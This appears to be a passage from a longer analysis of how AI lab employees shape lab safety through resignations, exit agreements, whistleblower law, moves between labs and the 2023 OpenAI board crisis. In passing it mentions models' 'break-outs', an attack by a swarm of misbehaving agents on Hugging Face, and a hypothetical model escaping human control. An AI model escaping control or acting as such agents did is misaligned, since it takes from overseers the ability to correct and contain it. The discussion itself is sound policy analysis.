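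Not everyone behind the drive shares the concerns that labs appeal to when they recruit on safety. Much of the impetus came from the Israeli military's use of Google's technology in Gaza, and one organiser told Steinhorn that American researchers worry more about AI's threat to human survival than about military contracts. The organiser also thought Anthropic's staff followed their founder and mission more blindly than staff elsewhere, though some of them were interested in organising too. This is a rival's impression, but at a lab that recruits through a mission, staff who trust their leaders to pursue it may see less need for an organisation that could oppose those leaders.

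## What public resignations reveal and change

Researchers who have lost faith in their employer can also resign and publicly say why. Outsiders can then learn something they didn't know. The lab loses a researcher and perhaps some of its reputation, and the resignation may prompt colleagues to object or leave too. But the lab also loses an internal critic, which was Hirschman's worry about exit. The benefits depend on whether anyone listens, but the lab loses the critic either way.

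### Why a sacrifice makes a warning credible

Outsiders can rarely check a claim that a lab is reckless, and the person making it may have a grudge or a new job at a rival. Outsiders have more reason to believe someone who gave something up to make the claim. Economists call such an act a costly signal. In Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), employers can infer from a degree that an applicant is able, because less able people would find it too hard to get one. Similarly, a researcher who fears a catastrophe might give up a million dollars to warn people, but someone who only dislikes a manager probably wouldn't.

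Suppose 100 researchers leave a lab, and 20 of them believe it is dangerously careless. If criticism costs nothing, 18 of those 20 publicly criticise the lab's safety, and so do 24 of the other 80, out of resentment or to get attention. Only 43 per cent of the critics are then sincere. If speaking out costs $1 million, perhaps 8 of the 20 still do it, but only 2 of the 80. Now 80 per cent of the critics are sincere, but outsiders hear 8 sincere warnings instead of 18. A lab that makes criticism expensive therefore makes its remaining critics more believable, but it also silences most of the people with sincere concerns.

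Making a sacrifice to resign shows only that a person means what they say, and sincere people can be wrong. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, notes that prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun considered AI's danger to humanity overhyped. A resignation can't show that they are wrong.

### OpenAI's departures in 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 and wrote online that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. He told Goldman that he had begun to worry before November 2023. That month, OpenAI's board fired Altman, who soon returned, and three directors focused on AGI safety lost their seats. "That sort of sealed the deal," Kokotajlo said. He thought he had probably done some good at the company, but he wished he had left earlier.

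Ilya Sutskever, who led the Superalignment team with Jan Leike, left in mid-May. He didn't criticise the company, and said he was confident it would build safe and beneficial AGI. Leike resigned the same week and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was describing a team he had run, and Fortune's report that the team never got the computing power it was promised supported his account.

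Other researchers left over the summer, including John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder. Kokotajlo estimated that by August only about 16 of some 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained. He described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up", though he couldn't speak for everyone's reasons. In October Miles Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness team, left to publish more freely. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

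Departures on this scale can change what the remaining staff are willing to say. Suppose 15 of the original 30 would have opposed management openly, and 10 of those 15 were among the 14 who left. That would leave 5 open critics among the remaining 16, reducing their share from half to less than a third. Kokotajlo warned those who stayed about groupthink. He said what counts as a reasonable view at a company depends on what most people there think and on their incentives, so it was "not surprising" that labs concluded that winning the race would be good for humanity.

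### Shares in exchange for silence

OpenAI's staff also had a financial reason to leave quietly. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that the company asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from criticising the company or mentioning that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose vested shares, which already belonged to them. Kokotajlo refused, expecting to lose about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

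The day after Piper's article appeared, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would. He said he hadn't known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' shares. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees it was releasing them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the company had made the same promise to them.

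This is the clearest case of a resignation changing a lab's policy. OpenAI had pressed people to sign, but it dropped the terms within days of publicity that Kokotajlo's refusal had helped start. The departures of Sutskever and Leike that week drew more attention to the story, and OpenAI's lawyers may have worried that the terms were illegal. But the company probably wouldn't have acted that week without the publicity. OpenAI gave up fairly little, because dropping the terms didn't delay any product. The change made it easier for former staff to warn people, but it didn't directly affect how OpenAI tested or released its models.

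Kokotajlo ultimately kept his shares, but his warning is still credible because he expected to lose them when he refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement. The old exit terms also make earlier silences hard to interpret. When someone left without complaint, outsiders couldn't tell whether that person was satisfied or had agreed not to criticize the company. Sutskever may well have meant his kind words about OpenAI, but readers at the time didn't know whether he was free to criticize it.

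### Four resignations in 2026

In 2026 four people at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly for quite different reasons.

| Who left | Stated reason | Known sacrifice | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February | Nothing specific; wrote that the world was "in peril" | Leadership of a safety team | No known change |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, February | Advertising in ChatGPT, and the risk that it would manipulate users | A research job | No known change |
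| Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI, March | The Pentagon deal | Leadership of hardware and robotics | OpenAI had already agreed to amend the deal |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September | Both labs were racing towards superintelligence | His first Anthropic shares and his career in the industry | Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, but gave other reasons |

Sharma led the Safeguards Research team at Anthropic, the lab that recruits hardest on safety. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes his letter to colleagues, which described "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Sharma was writing about himself and society as well as the company, so the remark is less damning of Anthropic than it sounds. He also didn't name any decision that Anthropic had got wrong, so managers who wanted to respond wouldn't have known what to change.

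Hitzig was much more specific when she announced her resignation in a New York Times essay, citing "deep reservations" about OpenAI's advertising strategy. Readers could judge her argument without trusting her, because they could see the advertisements. The essay would have been useful even if she had given up nothing by resigning. However, OpenAI stood to gain a large new source of income from advertising, and one researcher's departure was a small loss by comparison.

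Nolan quotes Kalinowski as saying that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". Altman had already conceded that OpenAI rushed the deal, and her statement partly confirmed this. She left too late to have caused the amendment, though managers may have known that some staff were close to leaving.

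### Jacob Coxon

Coxon's job was to make models more capable. He worked on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from a huge amount of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September he resigned in seven posts on X. According to Nolan, he wrote that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they didn't trust any other company to act responsibly.

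The posts contained little that specialists didn't already know. Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, and no single breakthrough made him leave. He gave two reasons in an interview with TIME, reprinted in The Bhutanese as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*: "it's obvious that things are speeding up", and "they're not under control". More senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023, according to Fortune (2026).

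But most of the public hadn't heard those warnings. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes millions of people discovering that leading researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction. Coxon therefore told outsiders mainly what people in the labs believe.

More revealingly, he told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pushing ahead. If that is a fair description of Anthropic, its staff's fear of what less careful developers might do is one reason it keeps racing, and recruiting more people with the same fear wouldn't slow it down.

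Coxon's sacrifice was real, but its size is uncertain. Anthropic shares start to vest after six months, and he told Axios he had been there for four. By waiting two more months, he could have collected his first shares before publishing the same posts. Axios contrasts him with researchers, particularly at Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and presumably kept their shares. Coxon also said he was leaving the industry altogether (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

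He still owned shares in OpenAI, which would have made the loss easier to bear. The shares could also have given him a reason to damage OpenAI's main rival, but he criticised OpenAI just as openly, and a public panic about AI could hurt both companies. His sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't make up for his short time at Anthropic. Some critics put that time at only six weeks, according to *I Agree With Jacob*, a post on a technology blog (paddo, 2026).

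According to paddo, Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days, compared with about 6 million for Leike's in 2024 and 1 million for Sharma's. paddo attributes the difference to the senior staff who publicly agreed with Coxon. They probably helped, but the models' break-outs that summer had also made people more willing to listen. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the post, which suggests that Coxon had planned for publicity.

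All this attention hurt Anthropic less than one might expect from the numbers. The company could easily replace a pretraining researcher who had been there for four months. The posts appeared while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, but it went ahead with the listing.

### The colleagues who stayed

Coxon urged other researchers to "call for different conditions" instead of carrying on with their work in silence. Several spoke up and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was "correct" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Solving alignment means making such a system reliably do what people intend.

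Samuel Marks, posting in a personal capacity, wrote that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". paddo says that two OpenAI safety staff also called for the labs to slow down.

Few employees would write such things just before their company sells shares to the public, and there were no reports that Anthropic punished anyone for it. Hubinger and Marks didn't resign, but they had little to gain from exaggerating, since a panic could have reduced the value of any shares they held. Their posts are therefore good evidence that Anthropic's researchers can speak freely about the dangers of AI in general.

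These statements are weaker evidence that staff can oppose the company, because Anthropic's leaders say much the same. According to paddo, Amodei told CNN within days, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Hubinger's estimate wasn't unusual either. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that humanity would lose control of AI, resulting in extinction or something similarly bad. It would be stronger evidence of Anthropic's tolerance if an employee wrote that the company should not have released a particular model, and then kept both their job and their influence.

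Coxon left and Hubinger stayed, although they agreed about the danger. Hubinger may well do more good by staying, since his job is to look for the missing plan. But outsiders can't tell from his post whether he has ever changed what Anthropic trains or releases.

### What Anthropic did next

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how it trained them. In November, Amodei reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that this work had begun.

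Admitting evaluators is a real change in conduct, but the timing is almost the only evidence that Coxon caused it. Amodei gave two other reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misbehaving agents could do. Anthropic was also moving in this direction before Coxon left. Semafor reported in June that the company wanted the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Four days would have been very little time to devise a plan involving outside organisations. Coxon may have affected when Amodei published the plan, and he probably made it harder for the company to back out.

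Anthropic didn't adopt Coxon's main suggestion. According to paddo, Coxon had written that a solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In November he still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, though he proposed legal speed limits to stop AI from taking over its own development completely. paddo concludes that Amodei's agreement with Coxon "cost nothing and changed nothing". That may be true of the remark on CNN, but it would be an unfair description of the commitment on evaluators, who may publicise things Anthropic would prefer to keep quiet.

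The resignation may have had more effect on politics. Huamani reports that Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon's concerns and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. However, paddo says Sanders was already drafting the bill.

### The right to warn

Coxon could speak without first accepting a large legal risk partly because of what earlier leavers had won. In June 2024, weeks after OpenAI dropped its exit terms, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

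- not to forbid criticism about risks, or to punish it by withholding money such as vested shares;
- to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- to let staff discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

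The last request is the most controversial. A company can't easily promise to tolerate leaks when a leak might help a rival or show criminals how to misuse a model. But without such a promise, an employee whose board ignores a serious warning has to choose between keeping quiet and breaking a contract. The signatories tried to limit the danger from leaks by asking companies to protect only those made as a last resort, and they accepted that staff shouldn't release confidential information needlessly.

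The labs have made some progress on the other requests. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. Anthropic admitted it had used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements and said it wouldn't enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. It later added a similar promise to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Google DeepMind acted later, after Sofia Liguori's resignation drew attention to its lifelong ban on criticism, much as Kokotajlo's had at OpenAI.

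### What the law protects

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report that their employer has broken the law. The signatories of the 2024 letter objected that "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated". It may be legal for a lab to train a model that its own staff consider dangerous, so staff who report it may not be protected.

California has partly closed this gap. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the governor's request, recommended whistleblower protection as a way to learn what developers don't disclose. The state then passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. It prohibits frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from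 a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably excludes a pretraining researcher like Coxon. The Act protects these employees if they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or managers and certain colleagues, but not if they go to a journalist or post on X. A catastrophic risk means, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident, so Hitzig's concerns about advertising wouldn't qualify.

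Suppose a safety researcher at a Californian lab believes that its next training run could produce a model that escapes human control. The researcher can tell the attorney general without losing their job if the danger is specific enough. But if the run is legal and the lab is following its own published framework, the attorney general may have no power to stop it. Publicity might work better, as it did against OpenAI's exit terms, but the Act doesn't protect the researcher for seeking it.

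The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report that their employer has misled shareholders. Anthropic is now listed and has to describe its risks to investors, so the Act could protect a researcher who reported that the company had lied about a serious danger. It wouldn't protect one who reported a danger that the company had described accurately. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would cover reports of substantial dangers from AI as well as reports of violations of the law.

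European law is broader in some respects. Since August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of its AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. Carelessness that is legal in California may therefore be a reportable breach in Europe. The directive also protects people who go public in some cases, such as when the danger is imminent, though it may not help someone who works in San Francisco. British law, which applies to Google DeepMind's London staff, protects workers who report a likely danger to health or safety whether or not it is illegal, but sets stricter conditions for going to the press.

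Even where the law protects employees, it mostly helps them after the employer has acted. A researcher who loses their job may win compensation a year or two later, by which time the lab will have released the model. The law also doesn't compensate people for the unvested shares they lose by resigning on principle.

### The resignations nobody sees

Outsiders usually learn that someone resigned over safety only if that person says so publicly. Suppose ten researchers leave one lab over safety and one says so publicly, while three leave another lab and all three do. The second lab would look three times as bad, although it lost fewer than a third as many people. It may even look worse because it lets people speak freely. OpenAI's exit terms must have kept some criticism from the public until May 2024.

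Decisions to stay are even harder to observe. One researcher may stay because managers agreed to run another month of tests, and another because a large block of shares vests in the spring. If the second researcher leaves in the summer, the resignation will look like a response to whatever the lab did that summer, though the doubts may be a year old. Vesting dates can therefore lead several people to leave at once even if the lab's conduct hasn't changed recently.

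Until 2026, as Nolan points out, researchers who resigned publicly over safety had mostly criticised OpenAI, and Anthropic had largely escaped such criticism. Anthropic may have behaved better or hired people less likely to object, or its employees may have stayed because its shares were rising so fast. A count of public resignations can't distinguish between these explanations.

Kokotajlo's rough headcount is more informative than most resignation letters because it includes people who left without explaining why. Labs could publish how many safety researchers leave each year and how many move to other teams. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could also interview departing staff in confidence, including those who would never post publicly about leaving.

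## Whether movement between labs disciplines them

Most people who leave a lab don't resign in public, and many take a job at another lab. Careless labs that kept losing staff to careful ones would have a reason to improve, even if nobody wrote a letter or gave up shares. Hundreds of these quiet moves might achieve more than a few famous resignations.

Four conditions have to hold for this to work:

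1. People leave because of how the lab behaves, not for better pay or a more interesting project.
2. Losing them costs the lab more than behaving better would.
3. Management knows why they left.
4. A safer employer will take them.

### Retention and movement figures

Two companies have measured movement between labs from public information. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, used LinkedIn profiles from 2023 and 2024 to calculate what share of each lab's recruits were still there after two years. Zeki Data, a British firm, tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies, using information compiled in August 2026. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports how many people each lab hired for every one who left.

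| Lab | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires per departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 3 (2025) |

Google DeepMind does well on the first measure and badly on the second, partly because of timing. Zeki's ratio for DeepMind was still about 12 in the second quarter of 2023, early in the period SignalFire studied. Zeki's figures for the other labs end in 2025, so they would not show any similar decline in 2026.

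Anthropic's 80 per cent two-year retention rate is based on rather few people. The company had 85 employees at the start of 2023 and 300 late that year, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. In a group that small, a two-point lead over DeepMind amounts to a handful of people. The rate is also a poor guide to Anthropic's present staff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports an investor's estimate that the median employee has been there for about nine months, so most haven't yet had the chance to stay two years.

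The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is more meaningful. If people leave at a steady rate, OpenAI's figure means it loses about 18 per cent of its staff a year, and Anthropic's means it loses about 11 per cent. Meta's figure is the least useful because LinkedIn doesn't list Meta's AI lab separately, so SignalFire had to count the whole company.

Hires per departure depend heavily on growth. A lab that loses a share d of its staff in a year and grows by a share g has to hire g + d, or 1 + g/d people for each one who leaves. Zeki puts annual growth in research and engineering staff at about 152 per cent for Anthropic and 97 per cent for OpenAI. If both lost 10 per cent of their staff a year, Anthropic would hire about 16 people per departure and OpenAI about 11. The reported ratios of 22 and 5.7 are much further apart, so Anthropic probably lost a smaller share of its staff than OpenAI, though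 many of its staff had only just arrived.

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. For DeepMind, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour.

Such ratios can make a small difference look large. If 80 people leave a lab of 4,000 for a rival, and 10 of the rival's 1,000 people move the other way, the ratio is 8 to 1, but the rates of leaving are only 2 per cent and 1 per cent. Managers at the larger lab might reasonably not treat a 2 per cent loss to this rival as an emergency.

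SignalFire didn't publish the number of moves behind its ratios, but Pasricha's headcounts allow a rough check on the one for OpenAI. In late 2023 OpenAI had 770 employees, about 2.6 for each one at Anthropic, so equal rates of leaving would have produced a ratio of 2.6 to 1. But OpenAI was also hiring more people. It had grown by 395 since February, while Anthropic had grown by 215 since the start of the year. If people had moved into these new jobs at random, only about 1.4 would have gone from OpenAI to Anthropic for each one who went the other way. The reported ratio is far higher, so engineers seem to have preferred Anthropic, though the ratio doesn't show why.

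### Why researchers move

SignalFire attributes Anthropic's success to its culture, including researchers' autonomy, flexible work and little emphasis on titles, and to Claude's popularity among developers. It doesn't mention safety. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, counts safety among the attractions, citing Jan Leike, who joined Anthropic after leaving OpenAI.

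The value of Anthropic's shares explains recent moves better than it explains the ones SignalFire counted. In 2023 OpenAI was much better known than Anthropic, whose shares were more of a gamble. By the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, some researchers wanted shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before a stock-market listing. Anthropic's interviewers had reportedly begun asking candidates how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, quotes one candidate who admitted to the interviewer that they wouldn't be happy, though more calculating candidates presumably answered differently.

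People left Google DeepMind for other reasons, and nobody in Nolan's account left over an unsafe release. Three current and two former employees told Nolan about large cash offers from rivals, low morale, the appeal of shares in companies that hadn't yet gone public, and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. Some researchers had joined to do open-ended science but ended up building products. DeepMind had also tightened its rules on publishing, with a six-month embargo on some papers. These rules have some bearing on safety because they made it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in Google's products.

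Movement between labs pressures managers to give researchers what they want, which may be a faster lab. If researchers leave because their lab is behind, managers can keep them by catching up. Departures from DeepMind also suggest mixed motives. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. If most had been looking for the most careful employer, the gap between Anthropic and Meta would probably be wider.

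Meta's recruiting in 2025 is a good test of how much safety matters to researchers, because safety was a small part of its pitch. That summer Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made personal offers to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple to staff a new superintelligence lab. Altman said in June that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million, and that none of his best people had accepted. He had an interest in making Meta look desperate, and several OpenAI researchers soon left for Meta.

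Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026), an automated search of press reports, lists 41 moves between frontier labs from January 2025 to August 2026, 24 of them to Meta. Keenable's *Meta absorbed the largest frontier-lab talent flow since 2025* (2026), which used the same tool, lists 20 moves, 12 of them to Meta. The totals are unreliable, and reporters mostly notice famous people. But Meta received about 60 per cent of the moves in both counts, so many researchers were willing to join a lab that doesn't recruit on safety.

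Anthropic seems to have resisted Meta's recruiting better than most labs. According to the news site OODA Loop, Amodei said that his employees were staying even though he had refused to match Meta's offers, which he thought would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta hadn't approached. This is some evidence that a mission can outweigh a very large salary. However, the account comes from Anthropic's chief executive, and employees who expected the company's shares to soar had less to lose by refusing. High pay didn't secure much loyalty at Meta either, where several prized recruits quickly left, according to Axios.

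Researchers' returns to OpenAI in 2026 also test whether they move in response to a lab's conduct. If they had left OpenAI because of its conduct, they should have returned only once it improved. In January, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz returned from Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up run by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati (Fortune, 2026). In *Pathways to AGI*, a study of how the main AI models came about, Fletcher and Khan (2026) suggest that the start-up may have run into trouble, or that OpenAI may have made better offers or had more resources for their kind of research. By August, according to Keenable, Zoph had moved to Google DeepMind and Metz to Meta.

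Those three had mainly worked on improving models after their initial training, so perhaps their moves shouldn't be expected to depend on safety. Lilian Weng is a harder case for the theory, because she had been OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety before co-founding Thinking Machines. She left the start-up in July 2026, saying that being a co-founder was affecting her health and that she wanted a more focused job. Days later, she was reported to be rejoining OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. She may well think this work needs people who understand safety, but her return isn't what one would expect if safety specialists were avoiding OpenAI until it changed.

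The best evidence that a lab's conduct can drive people out is that OpenAI's safety researchers seem to have left at a higher rate than the rest of its staff. At OpenAI's usual rate of turnover, five or six people in a group of 30 would leave in a year. Kokotajlo estimated that about 14 of some 30 AGI safety researchers had gone by August 2024. His count was rough, and some may have left because their leaders did, but ordinary turnover can't easily explain so many departures. The first condition therefore probably held for this group. But losing safety researchers may matter less to a lab in a hurry to release products than losing almost any other staff.

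### What a departure costs a lab

Labs fear losing some researchers. Nolan's 2025 article cites a Reuters report that OpenAI offered researchers retention bonuses of more than $2 million, and $20 million or more in additional shares, to stop them from joining Safe Superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever founded that company in 2024 to build a safe superintelligence before selling any products. OpenAI was competing for staff with an employer that made a stronger promise about safety, and it responded by offering money.

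Keeping ten such researchers at about $22 million each would cost $220 million. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or over $180 million a day. A lab of that size could keep all ten researchers for little more than a day's revenue, whereas delaying an important model by two months might cost far more.

Paying people to stay also suits managers because they can offer a bonus only to the researchers they most want to keep, without changing any policy. Bonuses will persuade people who have several reasons for leaving, but not those who think the lab is dangerous. The lab then loses its firmest critics and keeps everyone else, much as Hirschman's declining school lost its most demanding parents.

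Broader research supports the idea that AI workers' choice of employer matters to companies. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, used a database of about 535 million employment records to trace moves between companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. They measured how central each company was in the network of moves, giving more weight to links with other central companies. When a company's centrality rose by one standard deviation, its value the following year was about 2.3 per cent higher, after allowing for the size of its AI workforce. Investors and recruits may notice the same promising companies, so the rise in centrality didn't necessarily cause the higher value. Most of the companies also had nothing to do with frontier models.

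Li and colleagues also found that companies often lose their popularity with AI workers. In the United States, about 27 per cent of the most central tenth of companies in the AI network lost that status each year, compared with under 10 per cent in the network for other kinds of work. A lab that is popular with researchers therefore has some reason to worry about losing that popularity.

To respond well, managers also have to know why people left. Someone who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic gets a different safety policy, but also different shares, a different boss and perhaps some old friends as colleagues. Amodei's request that new recruits tell the companies they rejected why they did so helps a little. But managers who don't want to change anything can usually find a more comfortable explanation, such as a rival's bigger offer.

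The fourth condition is the easiest to meet for people at most labs. In August 2026 Anthropic had more than 500 open roles, including over 60 in AI research and engineering, according to Fore. But Anthropic's own staff have no safer lab to join if they consider it the safest frontier lab and still find it reckless, and Jacob Coxon left the industry altogether. Movement might therefore push other labs towards the safest lab's standard, but it puts much less pressure on the safest lab. That lab only has to stay slightly ahead of the next best, or have a better reputation.

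### The founding of Anthropic

The departures that led to Anthropic met most of the conditions unusually well. Fletcher and Khan report that a group of senior people left OpenAI together between December 2020 and February 2021 because they disagreed with its approach to safety. The group included Dario Amodei, the vice-president of research, and Daniela Amodei, who was in charge of safety and policy. It also included Tom Brown, the lead author of the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's most important model at the time, and Jared Kaplan, who had led work on scaling laws, which predict how a model improves as its size, data and computing power increase. OpenAI could hardly have missed the loss or the reason for it. The group started a new lab because no existing one was obviously safer.

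There is little sign that losing Anthropic's founders made OpenAI more careful. It released ChatGPT less than two years after they left, in the same year that Anthropic chose not to release its first version of Claude. OpenAI did publish a safety framework soon after Anthropic published one, but that was almost three years after the split. By then Anthropic was a competitor whose policy OpenAI could copy, and regulators were beginning to ask for such policies, so the founders' departure probably had little to do with it.

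The split may even have made OpenAI less careful, since it removed many of the people who would have argued for caution. It mainly benefited those who lost faith in OpenAI later. Leike and others could leave in 2024 without giving up frontier research because earlier leavers had founded a lab they could join.

### November 2023

The most successful threat to leave a frontier lab had a different aim. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman. The board governed the non-profit that controlled the company, and had a duty to the mission, not to investors. Helen Toner, then a director, later described a pattern of behaviour related to Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) quotes her in its coverage of the trial in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning that mission.

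By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated Altman, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to all of them (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had quit in protest. Noam Brown, a research scientist quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), said that unless Altman and Brockman returned, there would be "no OpenAI left to govern". Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and most of the directors who had fired him lost their seats.

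Staff had great power that weekend because they could all leave together. A researcher who quits alone loses a team, a codebase and access to a great deal of computing power. Microsoft's offer would have let nearly the whole company carry on elsewhere. Their departure would have ruined OpenAI, and the directors knew what the staff wanted. But Microsoft wasn't a safer employer, and the staff were objecting to the board's attempt to control the chief executive.

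The episode therefore shows that freedom to move can strengthen a chief executive against the board that is supposed to oversee him. A board can fire him fairly easily, but it has little left to govern if his employees follow him to another company. A popular chief executive with a rich backer can pose that threat without stating it.

The 97 per cent of staff who signed the letter did not necessarily all oppose caution, or even trust Altman. Sutskever had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and had helped to remove him, but he then signed the letter. He testified in 2026 that he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Others may have signed because the board explained itself so poorly, or because almost all of their colleagues had signed. Employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of their shares that valued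 the company at about $86 billion, and those shares would have been worth far less if the company collapsed.

OpenAI's rapid growth probably mattered too. Pasricha's figures imply that more than half of the staff had joined since February, after ChatGPT made the company famous. Many of those who had cared enough about safety to leave had been at Anthropic for almost three years. If they had stayed, the board might have had more than two dozen employees on its side, though probably still far from a majority.

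Investors as well as staff pressed for Altman's return, as South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported at the time. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, denied at the trial that he had demanded it. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports that he said Microsoft was trying to stabilise OpenAI and planned to hire its staff if necessary. But Nadella testified that he had worried about employees leaving en masse, according to Courthouse News, and that he had tried to stop Altman and Brockman from joining a rival or starting one. The threat of exit therefore influenced both OpenAI's board and its largest investor.

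Anthropic has since given its staff a formal role in similar disputes. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it listed its shares, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. The founders have 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary stockholder matters, and other employees receive a special class of shares that lets them vote on a few matters. Mowshowitz, a commentator who read the whole filing, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

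This could protect the mission if the trustees ever neglected it. It could also let a popular founder defeat trustees who wanted to slow the company down, this time by a vote instead of a threat to leave. The result would depend on who worked at Anthropic at the time, and the company's staff is changing even faster than OpenAI's was in 2023. Recruiting on safety might matter more in such a vote than in most decisions about individual releases, because the vote would give ordinary employees some of the authority they otherwise lack.

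### Where safety researchers end up

Researchers moving between labs affect those labs even when no manager responds. Fletcher and Khan mapped the careers of about 60 prominent people across some 40 organisations. They conclude that people interested in safety tend to leave OpenAI for Anthropic or new companies, while more commercially minded people stay or return. This concentrates safety expertise outside the largest lab. Their conclusion is an interpretation of a few well-known careers. Weng's reported return doesn't fit it, but the 2024 departures mostly do.

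Concentrating safety researchers at one lab is harmful if each additional researcher there does less good than the one before. Suppose a lab's chance of a serious accident each year is 7 per cent with 10 safety researchers, 4 per cent with 20 and 3 per cent with 30. If 10 people move from one lab of 20 to another, the first lab's risk rises by three percentage points and the second's falls by only one. An accident at one of the two labs is then more likely, even if everyone who moved is happier and more productive.

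The numbers would be different if the first lab had been ignoring its safety researchers. Their departure would then do little harm there, and they might do some good at a lab that listened to them. A researcher's decision to leave should therefore depend on how much influence they have at their current lab, as well as on which lab is safer.

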